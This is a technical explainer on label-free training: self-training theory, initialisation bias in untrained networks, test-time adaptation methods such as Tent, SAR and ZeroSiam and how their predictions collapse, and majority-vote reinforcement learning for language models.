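A start at exactly 90° stays at chance, but any deviation grows. Close to 90°, each step multiplies the deviation by about 1 + |μ|², which is 5 here. A start at 89° goes to 85°, 66°, 21° and 1.4° in four steps, and a start at 91° moves toward 180° just as quickly. In many dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to 90°. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction is typically about 1° from 90°, with equal probability on either side. With unlimited data, self-training from a random start would therefore end at 98% accuracy half the time and at 2% the other half.

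### With limited data

Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analyse the same averaging rule with a limited number of unlabelled points. For a starting angle below 90°, their formula gives the new angle in the limit of many dimensions. The new angle depends on the ratio of unlabelled points to dimensions. One step from 60° reduces the angle to 18° with ten points per dimension, and to 34° (95% accuracy) with one. With one point for every ten dimensions, the angle grows to 63° and accuracy falls from 84% to 82%, because the noise in the average outweighs what the pseudo-labels add.

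According to the paper's formula for labelled data, reaching 60° takes only about one label for every 12 dimensions, or 100 labels in 1,200 dimensions.

Many practitioners discard low-confidence pseudo-labels. Oymak and Gulcu find that this can help, mostly when unlabelled data is scarce. In the example with a 60° start, keeping only the points with |w·x| of at least 1 discards about half of them and cuts the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 16% to 4%. But with unlimited data, one step then reaches only 18° instead of 15°, because the filter keeps the points furthest along the old direction, so the new direction stays closer to it.

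Self-training can also get stuck when it reuses the same unlabelled points. In tests with 400 dimensions and 20 labels, three rounds with fresh unlabelled points in each round did noticeably better than 20 rounds on the same points. Oymak and Gulcu attribute this to the reused set having its own poor solutions where training can settle, which fresh data helps the classifier to leave.

### A start that is good enough

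Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, but it must have the same spread in every direction and become rarer further from the centre. They use gradient descent on a top-class term, a loss that falls as |w·x| grows. They rescale w to length 1 after each step because making w longer would otherwise lower the loss without changing any predictions.

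They prove that if the initial classifier's error is below a certain constant, self-training brings it within ε of the best possible error. In d dimensions, the number of unlabelled points needed is proportional to d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The proof shows that every step turns w towards μ at a rate at least proportional to sin²θ, so progress continues until the angle is small. They also prove that ordinary supervised training finds a good enough start with a number of labels proportional to d. This number doesn't depend on ε, so extra precision requires only more unlabelled data.

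The theorem's constants are very strict. For Gaussian noise, the initial error has to be below about 0.16%. With |μ| = 2, even the best classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover the worked example. The result about labels also requires each centre to be more than 100 standard deviations from the origin. These limits come more from the method of proof than from the problem. In the worked example with unlimited data, their loss works whenever w starts less than 90° from μ, because turning w towards μ always makes large values of |w·x| more common.

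### What the theorems leave out

Both papers study linear classifiers and two equally common classes, and the guarantees above assume round clusters. If the clusters are not round, the averaging rule can lower accuracy. For example, the noise might be three times as large in one direction at right angles to μ, with the starting direction leaning that way. The best accuracy is still 97.7%, and a start at 30° has an accuracy of 84%, the same as the 60° start among round clusters. But the first step of the averaging rule moves it to 38°, where accuracy is 78%, and the second moves it to 50°, where accuracy is 71%. With further steps, accuracy falls towards chance.

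The points as a whole have a variance of 9 along the stretched direction and only 5 along μ, so self-training tends to move toward the stretched direction. It recovers only if it starts within about 19° of μ, which means a starting accuracy of at least about 92%. From 10°, one step reduces the angle to 7°. A starting point that is better than chance may therefore not be good enough. How good it must be depends on the data, and unlabelled data alone doesn't show which direction separates the classes.

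Oymak and Gulcu give a related example in which the classes are well separated from left to right, but an even wider gap separates the upper points from the lower ones. A classifier that maximises its own margin splits the points along the wider gap. This wrong answer has the lower loss, so the search hasn't failed by the test from the two-class photograph.

They also prove that self-training can fail to improve a classifier when there is no gap between the classes. In their example, all the points form a single Gaussian cloud, somewhat longer along μ, and the true boundary cuts it in half. If we fit a new linear classifier to the pseudo-labels by least squares, it has exactly the same direction as the old one. The averaging rule does improve a good starting classifier, because it turns w towards μ. Least squares corrects for the cloud's shape, which cancels this effect. When there is a gap,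 and the noise is small enough relative to the gap, even least squares improves the classifier.

A model can get a good start from imperfect labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) shows that a model trained on noisy labels can improve by retraining on its own predictions, and that the gain grows as the share of flipped labels approaches one half. In the two round clusters, if 40% of the labels are wrong and there are ten labelled points per dimension, the errors mostly average out and the averaging rule gives a classifier with about 94% accuracy. Its predictions are therefore better labels than the given ones, which are only 60% accurate. If more than half of the given labels were wrong, the first classifier would start more than 90° from the true direction.

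### Why random weights are a poor start

A deep network has no single angle to measure. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that even "basin" is only an analogy for deep networks, because random batches of data, normalization layers and changing learning rates make training more complicated than rolling downhill. But the share of inputs that an untrained network assigns to each class is relevant and easy to measure.

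An untrained network can already favor one class, depending on its design. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed CIFAR-10's photographs of dogs and cats through small untrained convolutional networks, each with its own random weights. With one common design (ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group), networks most often put every photograph in the same class. With a different type of unit and average pooling, the most common result was an even split.

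The cause lies in the averages of the hidden units. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so its average over all inputs is positive. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights and adds them up, which gives each class's score an offset that is the same for every input. If the offsets differ by more than the scores vary between inputs, one class wins almost everywhere. Francazi and colleagues measure this with the ratio γ, the variance of the offset across random initialisations divided by the variance of the score across inputs. For two classes and a very wide network, their results imply that the share of inputs in the first class is

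Φ(√γ · Z),

where Z is a standard normal number that depends on the random weights. At γ = 0 the share is always one half. At γ = 1 every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and at γ = 9 two networks in three put more than 90% of the inputs in a single class.

Max pooling and inputs that aren't centred on zero can each create the bias, and depth amplifies it. Centring the inputs and shifting the ReLU units reduce it. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025), normalizing after the activation function split predictions nearly evenly between classes, while normalizing before it, which is more common, often left one class dominant.

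Untrained language models have a similar bias. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for up to 10.2% of the sequences, about 5,000 times the rate expected if all tokens were equally likely. The effect depends on the architecture, since the top token in a small LLaMA-2-style model never exceeded 0.09%.

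With balanced classes, this bias limits accuracy. If a two-class network labels 95% of the images as cats, its accuracy can't exceed 55%, and it mislabels at least 90% of the dogs. Ordinary training removes the bias, but Francazi and colleagues found that this takes longer when the bias is stronger.

How well training removes it also depends on the loss. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, started with an untrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, that gave one of CIFAR-10's ten classes an average probability close to 1. They trained it for 20 epochs with three losses, all of which use the true label:

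| Loss | Treatment of images with a low true-class probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Pushes hardest on them | All classes improve together |
| Blurry loss | Reduces their influence, and reverses the push below about 24% | Similar, but slower |
| Piecewise-zero loss | Ignores them below 10% | The initial favourite stays dominant and the other classes stay poor |

The last two losses are meant for data with wrong labels, where a low true-class probability may mean the annotator made a mistake. At the start of training, however, a low probability mostly means the network hasn't learned anything yet. Piecewise-zero loss uses a switch much like MACER's but applies it to the supervised loss, so it turns off the only signal that could correct the network's mistakes.

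If even a loss with labels can leave the network favouring the class it favoured at the start, there is no reason to expect a top-class term alone to remove that preference. The term would push up the same class on nearly every image, which would probably lead to collapse. A consistency term doesn't favour the leading class in the same way, but if the network already gives every image almost the same output, learning to tell images apart would barely reduce that term.

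Pretraining most of the network doesn't fully solve this. When Francazi and colleagues replaced the final layers of a pretrained image network with random ones, the bias remained, and it was stronger when the new part was deeper. If a new set of classes requires a new output layer, it is therefore better to train that layer on labels before turning on a label-free term.

### Retraining a good model without labels

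With a good start, label-free training can work very quickly. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, wanted the benefits of randomized smoothing without having to run a network on many noisy copies of every image. They took a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet with labels for 29 epochs, discarded the labels, and retrained it for a single epoch to minimise

½‖p(x + η) − p₀(x)‖² + (s²/2)‖∇f(x + η)‖².

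Here p₀ is the old model's output probabilities, p is the new model's, f is the new model's scores, and η is random noise added to half of the images. The first part ties the new model to the old one, as a fixed target would, and the second part penalises scores that change quickly as the image changes.

The resulting model ranked the true class among its top five guesses for 86.1% of unaltered images. This top-5 accuracy was 85.3% for the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues and 78.8% for SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing. Both baselines used labels throughout their training. The table shows the median perturbation that two attacks needed to push the true class out of the top five.

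| Model | Gradient attack | Second attack (DDN) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Label-free retraining | 2.76 | 1.07 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2.68 | 1.21 |
| SmoothAdv | 3.56 | 1.15 |

The new model is about as robust as the baselines. SmoothAdv is clearly the best under the first attack, and the new model does slightly worse than both baselines under the second.

Campbell and colleagues also retrained a network that had already been adversarially trained. Its median certified radius rose from 0.08 to 0.42, again after one epoch. On CIFAR-10, however, the method took five rounds of 200 epochs. The model from each round served as the target for the next, so mistakes had more opportunity to build up.

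These results depend on the labels that trained the original model. If p₀ came from an untrained network, the same loss would produce a smooth copy of its random predictions. The new model can differ from the original on some points, because smoothing can change the prediction for a point whose neighbours all belong to the other class. This corrects an isolated mistake, but it can also reverse a correct prediction about an unusual image.

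### Losses with labels need a good start too

Some losses that use the true label on every example also need a good starting point, so this weakness is not unique to label-free terms.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) applied ordinary adversarial training to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Training from random weights failed to reduce the loss once the attacker could change every pixel by more than about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. They then took a network trained against perturbations of 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. This network classified 90% of the test images correctly under attacks of size 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Raising the perturbation gradually from zero worked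 about as well, reaching 91%.

A low-loss solution therefore existed, but training from random weights didn't find it. This is the same search problem as in the comparison of losses above, although here every image had its correct label. Shaeiri and colleagues also plotted the loss along a straight line from the initial to the final weights. The loss had a hump along this line when training started from random weights with large perturbations, but was close to convex when it started from the pretrained weights.

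The starting point also has to be good in the right way. Weights from standard training, which give high accuracy but no robustness, didn't help. On CIFAR-10 the gains came at a price: going from 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy under the larger attack from 18% to 32%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 75%, compared with 87% for the baseline. (Some of the apparent robustness may be an illusion. Networks also seemed to train successfully on MNIST at 0.5 and above, where an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey.)

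Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that certified training with interval bounds similarly diverges easily or gets stuck at a degenerate solution unless it begins with a long warm-up. During warm-up, the network first trains normally, then with a gradually increasing perturbation radius. One earlier method used 900 of its 2,000 epochs for warm-up.

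Part of the trouble is that in an untrained network with a standard initialisation, the gap between a unit's upper and lower bounds grows on average by a factor of √n/4 per layer, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. With 1,600 inputs the factor is 10, so five such layers widen the gap by a factor of 100,000. Shi and colleagues chose smaller random weights, with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor per layer 1.

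Their other finding, which looks more like collapse, is that training tends to switch ReLU units off, because a unit that outputs zero for every allowed perturbation has perfectly tight bounds. A network with too many dead units can no longer classify well. To counter this, they added batch normalization and extra penalties during the warm-up. With all these changes, training took 160 epochs and reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly better than earlier methods that took 20 to 60 times as much computation.

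Sensitivity to initialisation is therefore not by itself evidence against a label-free term. But the failure of such a term is harder to detect from the training loss. When adversarial training with labels fails, the loss stays high, whereas a top-class term can reach almost zero loss with every prediction wrong.

### Preparing a model for a label-free term

The most reliable preparation is supervised training, preferably for the property that the later training needs. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained a model adversarially on a small-format version of ImageNet, then trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Accuracy under attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% when starting from random weights, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (87.1% and 87.3%). Non-adversarial pretraining gave no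 substantial robustness, much as Shaeiri and colleagues found on MNIST. All of this training used labels, so these results show the value of the starting point rather than of a label-free term.

Ramping, or gradually raising the weight λ on the label-free term, lets the supervised loss correct mistakes first. In the two-class example, the dog photograph started at z = −1 and settled at 20% on dog when λ was 4 from the beginning. If λ is 0 for the first two steps, the cross-entropy alone moves z to −0.27 and then to 0.30, just across the boundary. Switching to λ = 4 then raises the dog's probability from 57% to 92% in the next step. The final objective is the same in both cases, but with the delay, the photograph is on the other side of the peak when the label-free term is added.

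Ramping up λ doesn't correct an example that is still wrong when λ passes the threshold. For the top-class term, a trap forms just below 50% as λ passes 1. As λ rises to 4, the trap slides down to 20%, and the example moves with it. It is therefore better to tie the ramp to accuracy than to a fixed number of epochs. The schedule of Hashmi and colleagues starts with a low λ but raises it whether or not the mistakes are gone.

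For a consistency term, one can also start with a small perturbation radius and increase it during training, as Shi and colleagues do with their labelled loss. A smaller radius allows a larger weight before the term begins to trap mistakes. The evidence for this approach is indirect, since the published successes with a growing radius described here come from losses that use labels.

It also makes sense to check accuracy class by class on held-out labelled examples before switching the term on, because overall accuracy can hide a class that the model mostly gets wrong. A ten-class model that is right about 90% of the images in nine classes and 10% of those in the tenth has an overall accuracy of 82%. If the tenth class is dogs and the model calls most of them cats, the few correct dogs are outnumbered, and a top-class term will tend to turn them into cats as well. Francazi and colleagues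 (2025) found that when an untrained network favoured one class, the gap in accuracy between classes persisted well into supervised training, and overall accuracy mostly reflected the favoured class.

A reasonable minimum is for the correct answer to be the model's most common prediction within each class. Checking this takes few labels. With 50 labelled images per class, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points, small enough to tell 30% from 70% but not 45% from 55%. If a class fails the check, the options are to train longer on labels, collect more labels for that class, or leave its images out of the label-free term for now. Even a class that passes can contain a group, such as black dogs photographed indoors, for which most predictions are wrong, so the check is more useful when the labelled examples also record details such as colour and setting.

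## Image classifiers that adapt to new data without labels

A classifier trained on clear photographs often does badly on foggy or noisy ones. Test-time adaptation trains it further on the unlabeled images it receives in use. With no labels to correct its mistakes, the main protection against their becoming entrenched is the classifier's starting state.

### How Tent works

Most current methods build on *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). Tent lowers the entropy of a trained classifier's predictions by adjusting its normalization layers. These layers rescale each channel, meaning each feature that the network computes across an image. They subtract a mean μ and divide by a standard deviation σ, then multiply the result by a learned number γ and add another, β. For each batch of test images, Tent does the following:

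1. It computes μ and σ from the batch itself, in place of the values from training.
2. It predicts a class for every image and averages the entropy of the predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower that average, leaving all other weights alone.
4. It uses the new γ and β for the next batch.

The first step alone can repair a lot of damage. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear images, and 16 and 1 on foggy ones. Normalizing a foggy value of 17 with the old statistics gives 3.5, far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Normalizing it with the new statistics gives 1, because 17 is one standard deviation above the foggy mean.

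CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severity levels. At the highest level, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new values of μ and σ alone, and 14.3% with Tent. Lowering the entropy therefore accounted for only 3 points of the 26.5-point drop in error.

On a harder shift, where a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that also kept training on the labelled digits had an error rate of 38.7%.

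Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues say that Tent avoids the trivial solution of assigning full confidence to the top class because all the images in a batch share parameters. Sharing parameters makes it harder to sharpen each prediction separately, but it doesn't rule out collapse.

### Why accuracy rises first and falls later

Tent can raise accuracy even when it trains only on images that the network initially misclassifies. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, with moderate noise. They removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, ran Tent on the rest and measured accuracy on separate images. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. It still rose by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten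 guesses.

This seems to contradict the example of the dog photograph, where an entropy penalty reinforced the wrong answer. The results probably differ because noise distorts the features of all images in similar ways, and γ and β also act on all images at once. A change that makes the network more confident about misclassified images can therefore undo part of the distortion, which helps it classify other images too.

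The paper attributes the rise and fall in accuracy to changes in the embeddings from which the network's last layer computes the class scores. Early in adaptation, the embeddings of the test images form tighter clusters close to the centres of the training classes. Much later, the clusters are still tight but have moved away from those centres, and accuracy falls. Over runs of up to 50,000 steps, clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. During the decline, larger drift was associated with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Tight clusters give low entropy wherever they are, so the training loss can't be used to tell when to stop.

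The benefit of adapting to misclassified images disappears under severe corruption. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) adapted five networks using only the images the networks had misclassified at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. With Tent, average accuracy on the full test set was 21.7%, compared with 29.0% without adaptation.

### How predictions collapse

Whether Tent recovers or collapses seems to depend on how skewed the predictions are before it starts. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network on breast tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from hospitals that used different stains and scanners. They also ran Tent on ImageNet-C. The table compares the share of images that belonged to one class with the share the network assigned to it.

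| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before Tent | Predicted after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the network labelled only 15.0% of the images from hospital 5 as tumours, although 50.4% were, so it must have missed at least 70% of the tumours. Because most tumour images were already misclassified, entropy minimisation caused the rest to be misclassified too, as it did in the group of four dogs with only one correct prediction. At hospital 4, the network must have missed at least 26% of the tumours, and the skew nearly vanished.

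Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many images look like geysers. In that run, predictions concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches of 64 images.

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gradients of a ResNet-50 as Tent adapted it to images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the gradients stayed in a stable range. At severity 5, they grew sharply, then fell almost to zero as the model assigned nearly every image to the same class. By then the entropy was so low that Tent had almost nothing left to minimize.

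The network also became much too confident. Averaged over all 15 corruptions at severity 5, its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 25.1%, while its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 8.4% to 48.7%. Tent raised the accuracy of a vision transformer on the same images from 29.9% to 47.9%, so its effect depends heavily on the network.

The best evidence that the initial skew causes the collapse comes from an experiment that changed only the network's starting point. Before running Tent, Niu and colleagues trained the network for a few steps without labels to make its features less redundant and less biased towards particular classes. On noisy images sorted by class, Tent's accuracy without these steps was 2.6%, compared with 17.9% for the unadapted network. Tent's accuracy was 5.1% after two preparatory steps, 16.3% after four, and 33.5% after six. The experiment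 covered one network and one type of corruption.

Short tests can miss a collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no sign of collapse over 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In their main test, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across 75 combinations of corruption and severity. It lowered accuracy in only a few, mostly mild changes such as slightly altered brightness, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

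*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested existing methods on streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images (about 117,000 batches of 64) in which one corruption gradually replaces another. All but one of the methods eventually did worse than the unadapted network. Even on the easiest streams, Tent's accuracy averaged 3.9%, compared with 34.1% without adaptation and 42.6% when only μ and σ were replaced.

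### Filtering uncertain images

One remedy is to leave out images with high-entropy predictions, because these images tend to produce large, unreliable gradients. SAR, a method by Niu and colleagues, skips any image whose prediction entropy is above 40% of the maximum. This filter raised a vision transformer's accuracy, averaged over three difficult settings, from 37.2% with Tent to 52.9%.

The filter relies on confident predictions usually being right, so it lets confident mistakes through. Once a collapse is under way, the mistakes are the most confident predictions. Accuracy can collapse even with DeYO, a filter that also checks how much a prediction changes when the image's shapes are scrambled. When a ResNet-50 used DeYO to adapt to one corruption after another, with the images sorted by class, its accuracy was 46.1% on the third corruption, 7.4% on the fourth and 0.4% on the fifth.

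A filter can also be so strict that adaptation almost stops. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, the accuracy of a filtered method called EATA differed by an average of only 0.09 points from that of using new values of μ and σ alone. This is probably because EATA has a second filter, which skips an image if the cosine similarity between its output and a running average of earlier outputs is above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, and passes the filter. If it is spread evenly over CIFAR-10's ten classes, the similarity is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the filter skips the image.

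### Looking for flat minima

SAR also changes the gradient step, so that a few bad images that pass the filter do less damage. It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat regions, where a small change in the weights hardly changes the entropy. In the three difficult settings, the modified step raised average accuracy from 52.9% to 55.8%.

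SAR is based on the assumption that flat regions are good, but a collapsed network also sits in a very flat region because it has almost no gradient. A third part of SAR therefore restores the original weights when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. Even with all three parts, SAR's accuracy on the ResNet-50 fell to 3.0% on one corruption and 0.9% on another during the long sequence on which DeYO also failed.

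### Rewarding a balanced spread of classes

A class-balance term attacks the constant answer directly. The usual version averages the predictions over a batch and rewards a high entropy of that average, while each single prediction should still have a low entropy. With two classes, the loss is

average entropy − entropy of the average.

If a batch has five dogs and five cats, fully confident correct predictions have an average entropy of 0, and the entropy of the average prediction is 0.693, so the loss is 0 − 0.693 = −0.693. Confidently calling every image a cat gives 0 − 0 = 0, so this collapse no longer minimizes the loss. Swapping the two classes still gives −0.693, however, so the model needs a good starting point even with the second term.

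The loss also assumes that the batch is balanced. With nine dogs and one cat, confident correct predictions give a loss of −0.325, but confidently calling four of the dogs cats lowers it to −0.693. A large number of classes causes a similar problem even when the data are balanced overall. In a batch of 64 images with 1,000 classes, perfect balance would give each class a total probability of 0.064, which pushes the network towards vague predictions.

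SAR², Niu and colleagues' successor to SAR, avoids much of this. It keeps a running average of the features of each predicted class, so that a class counts equally whether it has one image in the batch or fifty. It then averages these class centres and penalises the network for classifying the result confidently. On shuffled images, averaged over two networks, Tent reached 36.5% accuracy alone, 46.0% with the usual balance term and 54.1% with the new one. SAR² also makes the features less redundant, and in the long sequence where DeYO failed, its average accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 30.6% without adaptation. But the class centres depend on the network's own predictions, so a mislabelled cluster still gets its own centre.

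Nielen and colleagues give images in over-predicted classes less weight in the entropy loss. If the network calls 85% of images normal and 15% tumours, each "normal" image gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and each "tumour" image 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33, so the two groups have equal total weight. On the breast tissue images, accuracy averaged 96.5% across pairs of hospitals, compared with 87.9% for Tent and 87.4% without adaptation, and no pair collapsed. Giving every image the same label with full confidence would still produce zero loss, but the weights change the direction of training before the network reaches that point.

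The method works less well on unbalanced data. A vision transformer's accuracy was 64.4% on shuffled ImageNet-C images but 42.2% when the images arrived sorted by class. Estimating each class's share over a longer run of incoming images raised accuracy on the sorted images to 56.2%.

### A second output that holds still

ZeroSiam computes two predictions from the same features. One goes straight through the classifier's last layer and serves as a target. The other first passes through an extra linear layer, the predictor, which starts out changing nothing. Training minimises the entropy of the second prediction plus its divergence from the target, and holds the target constant during each step. (This use of a constant is called a stop-gradient.)

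Suppose the target for the dog photograph stays at 73.1% for cat. Minimizing entropy alone would push the other prediction towards 100%. With the divergence added, the two terms balance at √0.731, or 85.5%. The prediction is still wrong, but less confident than it would be with entropy alone. In practice the target moves too, because training changes the features that both predictions share.

The loss itself doesn't exclude collapse, although Chen and colleagues argue that the asymmetry rules out constant answers. If both predictions put all their probability on the same class for every image, the entropy and the divergence are both zero. The protection must therefore come from the path that training takes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simple predictor picks up shortcuts, such as favouring one class, before the rest of the network does, and that the divergence then penalises them.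 A predictor that learns raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 47.3% to 64.1%, and one with fixed random weights raised it to 60.7%, so merely making the two outputs different accounts for most of the gain.

The next table averages the results of five networks on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Method | Shuffled images | Sorted by class | All corruptions mixed | Adapted only to mistakes |
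|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 33.5% | 30.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 38.0% | 38.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| EATA | 47.5% | 40.7% | 42.9% | 33.5% |
| DeYO | 43.5% | 43.1% | 38.1% | 29.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 50.1% | 52.9% | 44.2% | 52.0% |

ZeroSiam's lead is largest in the last column, where there are no correct predictions for filters to select. On the mixed stream of 750,000 images, the longest of the four tests, ZeroSiam leads EATA by only 1.3 points, and another method does better on two of the five networks.

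### Anchors and resets

EATA also penalises changes to the weights, especially to those that mattered most on the original data. This penalty limits how far the embeddings can drift. On the medium streams in *RDumb*, EATA's accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 1.1% for ETA, which is the same method without the penalty. The penalty relies on good weights for the new data being near the old ones, and it helps less when the original network is almost useless on the new data.

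RDumb runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. It matched or beat every earlier method tested in the paper named after it. A fixed schedule works only if collapse takes longer than the interval between resets, and Tent collapsed on foggy images in just a few hundred batches. Each reset also discards any useful adaptation.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents ASR, a method that resets a model only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average. ASR resets the layers nearest the output first, and resets more layers when the concentration is worse. Unbalanced data can trigger unnecessary resets, although a steady imbalance also raises the average, which makes them less likely. In one test, a more sensitive trigger caused more unnecessary resets but also improved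 accuracy.

One comparison tested many methods on the long streams from *RDumb*, using a ResNet-50. One of the methods, ROID, blends the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| SAR | 37.9% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA (ETA with an anchor) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
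| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

On the easy and medium streams, an anchor does about as well as regular resets. On the hard streams, where the original network is right about 1% of the time, EATA, which uses an anchor, does worse than no adaptation, and resets make the largest difference. Resets at fixed intervals are less dependable when the corruptions change at irregular times. On one such hard stream, they lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

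This comparison doesn't include ZeroSiam, SAR² or the reweighting method of Nielen and colleagues, and combining figures from different papers is risky because results for the same method can differ widely. For EATA on the hard streams, *RDumb* reports 8.7% and Lim and colleagues report 0.8%. For ROID on a ResNet-50 with images sorted by class, Niu and colleagues report 39.5% and Nielen and colleagues report 2.7%.

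### When strangers supply the images

Anyone who sends images to an adapting classifier also supplies its training data. In Tent, each image affects μ and σ for the other images in its batch, and it affects every later prediction through γ and β. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) treats this as a security problem and attacks Tent, among other methods. It also warns that entropy-based losses are sensitive to wrong labels, and here the labels are the model's own guesses.

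Adapting to even meaningless inputs can make a classifier much less accurate. Chen and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to random noise before testing it on foggy images. With one entropy-based method, CETA, accuracy on the foggy images fell from 67.3% to 27.2%, while with ZeroSiam it stayed at about 72%. Nobody designed the noise to cause harm, so the test provides little evidence of how ZeroSiam would withstand a deliberate attack. Filters offer only limited protection because they check whether the network is confident, not who sent the image or why.

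The safest defence is to carry nothing over from one image to the next. MEMO, for example, adapts to altered copies of a single image, predicts the image's class and then restores the original weights. In Niu and colleagues' tests, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 39.1% regardless of the images' order, but SAR² reached 64.6% on images sorted by class. MEMO also took about 15.5 hours to process 50,000 images with a ResNet-50, while Tent took less than two minutes.

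A compromise that uses fewer resources is to keep separate values of γ and β for each user and never mix users in a batch, so that harmful images affect only the person who sent them. These values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, so storing a set for each user takes little space. The operator can also test each adapted version regularly on a small set of labelled images and restore the original values if accuracy drops.

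## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model can also train on the questions people ask it. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, does this without an answer key:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same question, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution whose answer matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
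4. A training step makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Most of the research is on mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two final answers match.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With eight samples and ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins the vote about 71% of the time (59% outright, plus half of the 23% of votes that tie). With 64 samples, it wins about 95% of the time. Taking more samples identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but this only helps if that answer is right.

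Some rewards can still be right when the pseudo-label is wrong. *CoRE* (2026) points out that a model's errors often scatter over many answers. Suppose two of eight samples give the wrong answer 12, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The pseudo-label is then 12, but the other six samples correctly get a reward of 0. This protection fades as the answers converge, and once all eight samples answer 12, all eight rewards are wrong.

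*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this decline in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, trained with majority votes. As the model's answers became less varied, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed at around 70%.

### Sharpening the model's preferences

The majority-vote reward is a top-class term in which the top answer is determined by a random sample. Related rewards use the model's own probabilities instead of a vote, much as Tent lowers the entropy of an image classifier's predictions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences.

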